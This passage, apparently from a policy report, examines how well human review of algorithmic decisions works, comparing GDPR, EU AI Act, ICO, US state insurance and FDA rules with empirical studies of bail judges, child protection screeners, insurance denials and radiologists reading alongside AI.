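The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had already described meaningful review in its guidance on AI and data protection, written under the old Article 22. Reviewers should have real influence, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, and take additional factors into account. The mention of additional factors comes closer than anything in Article 22 or the AI Act to expecting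 a reviewer to have extra information. But the guidance is not statute, and it doesn't specify the factors or where the reviewer should find them.

The ICO also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. This is a better test than the override rate alone, because a reviewer whose notes record a phone call and a checked payslip can agree with the software 98% of the time and still have been involved. But such notes don't show that the review improved the decisions.

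### Denials of health insurance claims

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. Several states now restrict the use of software in these decisions. Their rules usually apply only to denials, so an insurer can approve requests automatically but needs a clinician to refuse them.

Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. This rules out signing a batch of denials prepared by software. But the statute doesn't list the records the director must read, and a director who reads the same file the software used and reaches the same conclusion appears to comply.

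California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, is more specific. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

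That list would give the physician an advantage over software that had only a diagnosis code. However, the same statute requires the software to base its determination on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the provider described and other relevant information in the record, and forbids it to rely solely on data about groups. If an insurer complies fully, the physician and the software may therefore have the same documents. The rule improves the information available to both, but it may remove the physician's advantage. The physician would still have one if the insurer also arranged a call with the treating doctor, which the list doesn't mention.

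California requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically and revise it to maximise accuracy and reliability, but this requirement does not cover the physician's review of the software's output.

A physician who reviews only denials can turn them into approvals but never sees the software's approvals, so review can reduce wrongful denials but not wrongful approvals. A legislature that considers a wrongly denied treatment much worse than an unnecessary payment has good reason to accept this. On that view, physicians could be wrong about most of their overrides and still do more good than harm, because each correct override prevents much more harm than a mistaken one causes.

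### Software advice that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers human review for a different purpose, to decide whether software is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation when diagnosing or treating a patient.

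The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, describes what the professional should be able to see, including the inputs the software needs, a plain-language account of its logic and the data behind it, the results of any validation, and relevant gaps in the patient's information. A doctor can readily check a program that recommends a drug because a named guideline recommends it for patients with a certain test result, but would find it much harder to check a model that weighs thousands of variables.

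The test is whether the software lets clinicians see the information and reasoning behind its recommendation. A product can qualify even if busy doctors never open the screen that explains its advice. The test also doesn't require clinicians to have any additional information about the patient.

Software that qualifies is exempt from the FDA's device requirements, under which a manufacturer may have to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. The possibility of human review replaces FDA scrutiny, although nobody has to show that clinicians catch the software's mistakes. Software that reads X-rays is not exempt, even if a radiologist checks its output carefully. This distinction is sensible because clinicians in the imaging experiments often failed to improve on a stronger AI.

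### Ben Green's objection

The rules differ a good deal on the first three questions and hardly at all on the fourth.

| Rule | What the reviewer must see | Power over the result | Information beyond the system's inputs | Proof that review improves decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | All relevant data, under the guidelines | Authority to change it | The person's own account, if they object | Not required |
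| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The output and the means to interpret it | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | Not required | No specific test |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | All input data, under ICO guidance | Authority to reject it | "Additional factors", under ICO guidance | Not required |
| Arizona HB 2175 | Not listed | Decides on each denial | Not expressly required | Not required |
| California SB 1120 | Provider's recommendation, history and circumstances | Only a clinician can deny, delay or modify | Only if the software lacks part of the record | Required for the tool, not the review |
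| FDA exemption | The basis of the recommendation | Clinician decides | Not required | Not required |

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some require that officials have discretion to override the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All depend on people being able to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't, and argues that this undermines the whole approach. People follow bad advice, reject good advice, and sometimes add biases of their own.

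Green also argues that such a policy can do harm by legitimising an algorithm without correcting its flaws. An agency that wants to use an unreliable or unfair algorithm can point to the official who checks each result, and the public may accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the official gets the blame, though the agency chose the algorithm and the developer built it.

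Under the GDPR and the FDA's exemption, involving a human can remove a legal protection without anyone having to establish that the human provides an equivalent one. A bank can take its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR by adding an underwriter, and a manufacturer can avoid the FDA's device rules by making its software's reasoning reviewable. The SCHUFA ruling limits this way of avoiding Article 22 for credit scores but doesn't eliminate it.

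Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, similarly warns that human review can become "procedural theater" under new rules for government AI in American states such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana. In Spatola's research, systems that gave people direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A reviewer who passes a test on the first day may therefore fail it a year later, which is a reason to keep testing reviewers while a system is in use.

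Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence, and could reject the proposal. For example, a welfare agency that planned to have caseworkers check every recommendation would have to run a trial of that arrangement and publish the results.

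The premise that people can't correct algorithms is too general, though. It fits the experiments in which reviewers had the same information as a system that was better at the task. It fits less well where reviewers learned something new, such as the explanations Zhejiang loan officers got for a lawsuit or an odd cash flow. The objection therefore applies most strongly to rules that a reviewer can satisfy by rereading the system's inputs, including most of those in the table.

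### Review as a right to be heard

Defenders of human review can reply that accuracy was never its only purpose. In the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice lists the safeguards that national law must provide when it authorises automated decisions. These include sound statistical methods, measures to minimise errors and, as a separate item, the rights to human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision. If human intervention served only to reduce errors, a sufficiently accurate system would make it unnecessary, but the Court sets no level of accuracy at which the right no longer applies.

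Someone whose benefits stop because a database wrongly records a second income needs an official who will listen, has the power to restore the payments, and must give reasons that a court can examine. The need is just as great if the system is right in 99% of other cases. Even when the agency was right to stop the benefits, the recipient may have a fair claim to an explanation from someone accountable for the decision.

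This reply is a strong defence of reviewers who hear objections under the GDPR or the UK's new articles, because they deal directly with the person objecting and can learn new facts from them. It is much weaker for an underwriter who silently checks every recommendation, since the applicant never speaks to the underwriter and may not know that one exists.

The reply also does not justify a rule whose stated purpose is to reduce risk, such as Article 14. It is fair to ask whether oversight under such a rule prevents harm. Green's demand for evidence can also apply to the other purposes of review. An agency that keeps reviewers so that people can contest decisions could report how many people objected, how long they waited, whether they received reasons that addressed their objections, and how often reviewers changed the result when the objection was right.

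## Review in courts, child protection, public benefits and health insurance

Bail judges and child protection workers usually know facts about a case that the risk score leaves out. In a study of 62 bail judges, about nine in ten still did worse than the algorithm they overruled, which suggests that additional information is not enough to make review worthwhile. Child protection workers seem to have done better, although the evidence that they improved on an algorithm alone is indirect.

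### Sixty-two bail judges

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied these decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The law there lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges, then recommends release or detention.

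The judge gets a report with the recommendation, the facts behind it, and facts that the algorithm ignores, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address, and whether the defendant is homeless. A court officer may also note aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness or signs of dangerous mental illness. Judges generally decide from this report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

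In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one simply because the lenient judge releases riskier people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

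Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released (the selective labels problem). To get around this, the researchers used the court's shift system, which assigns defendants to judges almost at random. A judge who released every defendant below a certain score would show the misconduct rate for that whole group. Few judges release everyone, so the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of score cutoffs.

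The results depend on that extrapolation. With no assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be from 0% to 98%. The extrapolation puts that share at 90%, with a standard error of 6 points. A more cautious version, which extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, gives at least 87%.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. Misconduct among the released defendants was 15.9%, but the extrapolation suggests it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since they released 83%, these figures imply that the people they detained would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%, lower than that of the people they released. The 9% is very rough, because an error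 of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points.

Other goals the judges might have had, such as preventing violent crime or treating racial groups equally, do not seem to explain the results. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, counted only new crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

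### What the better judges did with the extra facts

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The difference between judges doesn't seem to be luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second. Experience and political affiliation didn't predict who did well, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

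The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify which judges make up the 10%. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. This second group, called "high-skill", probably includes some judges who also did worse than the algorithm, but less clearly.

The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on the algorithm's inputs. To find out how the judges' additional information affected their decisions, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from those inputs alone, so that it imitated how the judges treated the recorded facts but left out whatever else they knew. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that the additional information helped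 them. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so they would have made better decisions without the additional information.

Low-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to the aggravating factors, which are informative. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important in setting bail than the high-skill judges did. High-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

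The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and the comparison includes only 62 judges. But all of them received the same kind of report. The additional information therefore made it possible to do better than the algorithm, but most judges used it badly enough to do worse. A court couldn't have distinguished the two groups by their override rates.

Closer public attention doesn't seem to help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to their usual decisions.

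### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge did better than the algorithm, which seems to point the other way. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine facts about a defendant, including age and past convictions, to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge either imposes cash bail, which the defendant must pay to be released, or accepts a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The judge also holds a hearing, which can reveal facts that the scores omit.

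Ben-Michael and Greiner used interim data on 1,891 cases from this trial to demonstrate their method of comparing people, AI, and people with AI. A random half of the cases came with the PSA's recommendation. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
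| Judge and PSA disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it somewhat more often, but accuracy did not change significantly. The judge still went against it in about a quarter of cases, mostly to be more lenient.

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have had. On its own, it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. When given the PSA's inputs, Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also too harsh. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had suggested that the PSA's recommendations may be harsher than necessary.

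Part of the judge's advantage comes from where the PSA's formula sets its cutoff. If 5% of defendants would commit a violent crime when released on a signature bond, which is about the rate observed in the trial, a rule that imposes cash bail on 36.5% must misclassify at least 31.5% of defendants, however well it ranks them. A judge who imposes it on 25.2% can misclassify at most 30.2%, even if none of the people chosen would commit a violent crime. The judge would therefore have a lower error rate no matter which defendants were chosen, and the county could remove much of the PSA's disadvantage by raising its cutoff.

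This also helps explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they compared skill at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Ben-Michael and Greiner compared the judge with the recommendations as issued, which is the relevant comparison for a county considering whether to adopt them unchanged. The Wisconsin results also come from a single judge, who could have been unusually good or bad.

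### Studies that measure only agreement

Many studies of courts measure whether judges follow an algorithm's recommendations, but not whether doing so improves their decisions. For example, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for instance, face less blame if a defendant released on an algorithm's advice commits a crime.

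Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on judges and risk scores and conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence on when this helps. Another measure of agreement comes from a laboratory study they cite, in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

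Their review also covers sentencing in Virginia, where a risk score recommends some offenders for alternatives to prison. Judges' departures from the recommendations favoured some groups, such as married or employed offenders, but led to longer sentences for Black offenders. Following every recommendation would have shortened sentences but slightly increased reoffending. This estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which may be false if judges knew something relevant about them.

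Whether the judges' overrides made things worse depends on how one weighs the harm of imprisonment against the harm of crime. Sentencing judges may also consider punishment and deterrence, so a judge who departs from a risk score hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk.

### When the risk score was wrong

Child protection hotlines can show whether workers notice a faulty score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They hear the caller's account and can look up the family's history in county records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses those records to calculate a score from 1 to 20, but doesn't use what the caller says. If the estimated risk that a child will be placed in foster care is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, which a screener can override only with a supervisor's approval.

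After the tool launched in 2016, a technical fault gave it some wrong inputs, often by recording zeros where a family had a history. Many scores were close to correct, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the original and corrected versions.

Screeners investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the rest. When the label was wrong, they investigated only 57%. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families whose score was too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

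The screeners had information from the call, which the tool would have lacked even without the fault, and they could see the correct version of the county records that the tool was supposed to use. Some of their benefit therefore came from protecting against a data fault, which the county could also have done with an automatic check for implausible zeros. Screeners can still be useful for faults that nobody has thought to check for.

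The recalculated scores are an imperfect reference standard because they partly reflect changes made to a case after the call, such as a new entry for who harmed the child. If investigations lead to changes that raise the score, screeners will appear to have spotted risk that the records showed only later. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the faulty zeros.

Services are also an indirect measure of whether a screener was right. The agency's own staff decide who receives them, and the study has no data on whether the children later came to harm. The study shows that screeners didn't follow the tool blindly, but it is weaker evidence that their overrides protected children. The screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and people trained with it might be less inclined to check the records themselves.

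### A trial with 4,681 children

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) used a randomised trial in a large Colorado county to measure harm to children. Teams of about five social workers there decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be placed in foster care within two years.

The score summarised several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection. It didn't use the new allegation, because the county didn't upload the text of reports to the state servers that ran the model. The workers knew the allegation, and in some cases that was decisive. For example, a child with no history would get a low score even if the caller had just described clear sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate.

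The researchers followed the children through hospital records and combined six kinds of visit, including those for injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, although that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). The teams investigated about 30% of cases with or without the score, so the improvement didn't come from more investigations.

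The teams' decisions about which children to investigate had almost no relationship to the score, whether or not they could see it. But they seem to have chosen better when they had it. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. The tool gave no explicit recommendation, so there is no override rate to report.

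When the teams had the score, their notes included more about who had custody, other children in the home, and what was new compared with the family's past. The score may have helped by saving workers from piecing together the family's history, leaving them more time to consider how the new allegation fitted it. Almost all the benefits were in complex cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes.

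This is strong evidence of augmentation, since the teams did better with the algorithm than without it. It is harder to establish whether they did better than the algorithm would have done alone, because the law didn't allow a group in which the algorithm made the decisions. Grimon and Mills simulated such a group by assuming that the agency investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

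The simulation favoured the algorithm. It assumed that any child whom the workers investigated but the algorithm would have passed over would have been no worse off without the visit. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, it tested a range of possible benefits. Under realistic assumptions, the teams with the score still had slightly better results than the algorithm alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract concludes that teams with the score would outperform the algorithm alone. That is plausible given how much the assumptions favour the algorithm, but the simulation doesn't prove it.

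The results on fairness are more clearly in the workers' favour. Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. But the score may have corrected a bias among the workers. They investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children when they couldn't see the score, and the gap nearly disappeared when they could. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

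Allegheny's "mandatory" label raises the question of whether high scores should automatically trigger an investigation. In Colorado, teams chose not to investigate some children with the top score. Later harm to these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team couldn't see the score, but only about 0.1 when it could. Workers who could see the score had already found most of the children whom an automatic rule would have caught.

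The Colorado teams and the bail judges had additional information, but the teams used it much better. Several differences might explain this. The new allegation is central to a child protection decision, whereas much of the extra material in a bail report is only weakly related to misconduct. The social workers also discussed each case until they agreed, while the judges decided alone. Neither study varied these conditions, so the studies don't show which of them mattered.

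### Can overseers stop an AI from discriminating?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested overseers who had no extra information except what they weren't supposed to use. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

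The professionals saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. One group had an AI that used all six facts and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A second group had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had no AI. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned the first group that relying on theirs could lead them to discriminate.

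Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory AI equally often, in about 55% of cases, when a coin toss would match the AI about half the time whenever it favoured one of two applicants. Their oversight still didn't prevent the discriminatory AI from biasing decisions. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because participants overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred. Italian and German participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

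The experiment measured discrimination, so it doesn't show whether overrides led to better hires or safer loans. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Removing gender from the model reduced gender bias more than warning people about it did. A company would benefit less from that change if its reviewers could still see an applicant's gender and act on it. It could hide such details from both the model and the reviewers.

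### Fraud findings in unemployment benefits

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare comparison of benefit decisions made with and without staff. Between 2013 and 2015, its software, MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The agency later reviewed those findings and announced in 2017 that 85% of the roughly 40,000 made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the roughly 22,600 that had involved a person in some way.

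Staff may have prevented many false accusations, but the agency didn't assign cases to them at random, and they may have handled the ones where fraud was easier to establish. The figures also don't show what staff knew that the software didn't, or how often they overruled it. Even if staff caused the whole difference, nearly half of the accusations they were involved in were false. Reviewers can easily improve on a system this inaccurate, but it may still be unfit for use with their help.

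### Health insurance denials

Disputes over insurance denials often concern whether a doctor reviewed the case at all. In 2023, ProPublica reported from internal company documents that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged treatments that weren't on Cigna's list for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that the system sped up payment for routine tests.

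Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is right, the doctors' review could hardly have changed any decision, whatever information they had. The denials may still have been correct, since a simple rule can be right about routine claims.

In a lawsuit filed in 2023 against another insurer, UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off elderly patients' care, and that the algorithm has an error rate of 90%. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. The plaintiffs base the 90% on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but they also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the reversals establish errors in fewer than 1 in 500 denials and provide almost no evidence about the rest.

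Figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, show how wide the uncertainty can be. According to the health policy organisation KFF, these insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023, or 6.4% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those. For every 1,000 refusals, that means:

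| | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 96 |
| Appealed and upheld | 21 |
| Never appealed | 883 |

If every reversal corrected an error and every unchallenged refusal was right, the error rate would be 9.6%. If every unchallenged refusal was wrong, it would be 97.9%. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, which would make the true rate lower than the 81.7% reversal rate among appeals. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

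An appeal can also reverse a refusal because the second reviewer has new information, such as a missing test result sent by the doctor. A second look at the original file might have produced the same refusal, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer misjudged the file.

A random sample of refusals avoids the problem of who chooses to appeal. The inspector general of the US health department had experts check a random sample from one week in 2019, and estimated in a 2022 report that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample comes from an earlier year and includes refusals made without any algorithm, so it can't settle the dispute over nH Predict. But it shows that the error rate among all refusals can be far from the reversal rate among appeals.

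## Choosing the order of judgment, the cases to review and the workload

An organisation that keeps its reviewers has to decide when they see the AI's recommendation, which cases they review and how long they spend on each. These choices affect how independent the reviewers' judgment is. A reviewer who has already seen a wrong recommendation is more likely to make the same error, and a second opinion adds little if it is wrong on the same cases as the first.

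### Four ways to arrange a review

| Arrangement | What is independent | When information is the same | When the reviewer knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the recommendation first | Only the AI's answer | Quick, and pulls a weaker reviewer towards a stronger AI | May stop the reviewer from looking for new facts |
| Reviewer records a judgment first | The AI's answer and the reviewer's first judgment | Disagreements show which cases deserve another look | Reviewer gathers facts before the AI can influence the search |
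| Both judge separately and a rule combines them | Both judgments | Benefits from errors the two don't share | A fixed rule may give a decisive fact too little weight |
| Reviewer sees only selected cases | Depends on what the reviewer sees | Saves time for cases where the reviewer does better | The AI can't tell which cases involve facts it lacks |

Suppose lending software recommends refusing a loan, and the underwriter sees the recommendation before judging the application. If the underwriter agrees, that is weak evidence that the refusal is right, because the same underwriter might also have agreed with an approval. But showing the recommendation first is quick, and it improves the underwriter's decisions if the software is better than an underwriter with the same information, although in that case the lender could usually do better still by dropping the review.

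Underwriters who must record a decision before they see the recommendation have to read every file in full, which takes longer, but the lender learns where they and the software disagree. This order is most useful when underwriters have additional information, because they make their phone calls before they know what the software recommends. It also produces the uninfluenced human judgments that the swapping test requires.

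When a rule combines the underwriter's and the software's separate judgments, the underwriter can't overrule the software. This prevents bad overrides but also limits good ones. A rule that gives the underwriter's estimate a weight of 23% applies that weight even when the underwriter discovers a forged payslip, so it needs an exception for decisive facts.

Reviewing only some cases saves the most time, and in the chest X-ray experiment the best plan gave most cases to either the AI or an unaided radiologist. Software often selects the cases in which its confidence is low. This makes sense if the reviewer has the same information and does better on those cases, but it won't find cases like Meehl's broken leg, in which the reviewer knows a decisive fact that the software lacks. A lender therefore also needs other ways to trigger a review, such as an applicant's objection.

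### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

When reviewers see a recommendation first, a wrong one can make them much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

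Many of the radiologists went along with wrong suggestions even though they had everything they needed to disagree. But these figures measure only the harm from wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether the radiologists would have done better overall with no suggestions, or by recording their own ratings before seeing them.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other group answered with ordinary reference tools, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. In both groups, the AI also compared the two answers and critiqued each diagnosis.

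Doctors averaged 75% with reference tools alone, 82% when they saw the AI's answer after forming their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

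The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group. The 90% in the abstract is a median, while the doctors' figures are averages. Since the AI's average comes from only 30 answers, the trial can't establish whether the doctors improved on the AI's answers or made them slightly worse.

The trial used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors with an ordinary chat window scored far below GPT-4 alone. Showing doctors a full answer to every case seems to have closed much of that gap, although the doctors in the later trial also had more experience with AI.

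In the second-opinion group, doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI unexpectedly tended to repeat them even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% in a matched sample from the group in which the AI went first. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion should have the AI answer before giving it the reviewer's judgment.

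### Recording a judgment before the AI's answer appears

Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in 2021, is a well-known example of a record-first design. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Paige Prostate*, the software identifies prostate biopsy images that are suspicious for cancer and marks the spot most likely to contain it. The FDA reports that in the study behind the authorisation, 16 pathologists each assessed 527 slides (171 with cancer and 356 without), once unaided and once with the software's help.

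TinyFish, an AI company, reports that the pathologists had to enter their unassisted classification (cancer, no cancer or defer) in an electronic form before the software's finding appeared. It argues that this written record enforces the order, because busy staff would otherwise soon skip the unassisted classification. But the form was part of the study. Unless a hospital that bought the software also built such a record into its own system, its pathologists could glance at a slide, wait for the software's finding and then decide.

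A record-first design can limit the second look to a small number of cases. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate* reports that the software alone flagged 94.5% of slides with cancer and 6.0% of those without. Suppose a pathologist reads 1,000 slides, 300 of them with cancer, and records "no cancer" for 30 of the 300 and for all 700 others. If the 30 missed cancers are no harder than average for the software to detect, it will flag about 28 of them, along with 42 cancer-free slides. The pathologist then has 70 slides to check again, 40% of which have cancer. If the missed cancers are also hard for the software to detect, and it flags only half of them, the pathologist has 57 slides to check, 26% of which have cancer.

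People are likely to defend an answer once they have written it down, which may be why clinicians in the 2025 review of clinical studies did worse when they made their own diagnosis first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the second-opinion group's scores on the final diagnosis and next steps didn't change in most cases, but rose in 52 and fell in 12.

### Two readers of the same mammogram

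Breast screening has long used two reviewers with the same information. In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague, and this panel decides whether to recall her for more tests.

A second reader can help even when both readers see the same mammogram, because someone who reads hundreds of mostly normal mammograms a week will sometimes overlook a cancer that a colleague would see. The argument about identical loan files applies only if the first reader already makes the best possible use of the image.

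In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI as an independent third reader for 15,356 women at one German screening unit. The radiologists didn't see its results until the panel met. The researchers then worked out what smaller combinations of readers would have found.

| Readers | Cancers found | Cases sent to the panel | Women recalled |
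|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (average) | 88 | 887 | 494 |
| AI | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 110 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

A second radiologist found 17 cancers that the first had missed. If average radiologists missed cancers independently, two of them would both have missed about 6 of the 115 cancers. Both missed 10, so their errors overlapped somewhat. The true overlap is probably larger, because nobody knows how many cancers all three readers missed.

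Replacing the second radiologist with the AI would have found about five more cancers and led to 15 more recalls. It would have saved one reading per woman but sent 445 more cases to the panel. Keeping both radiologists and adding the AI found 10 more cancers than double reading, but led to 861 more panel discussions and 149 more recalls.

The row for the AI also includes human review, because the panel dismissed about two-thirds of the cases the AI flagged. The kinds of cancer also matter. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a relatively low-risk type, while the 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which are aggressive.

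### How panels treat a case that only the AI flagged

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study of 54,991 women also used an AI as an independent third reader. One radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues examined what the panel did with each kind of case. The first two columns of figures come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is the product of the two.

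| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Had cancer, of those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
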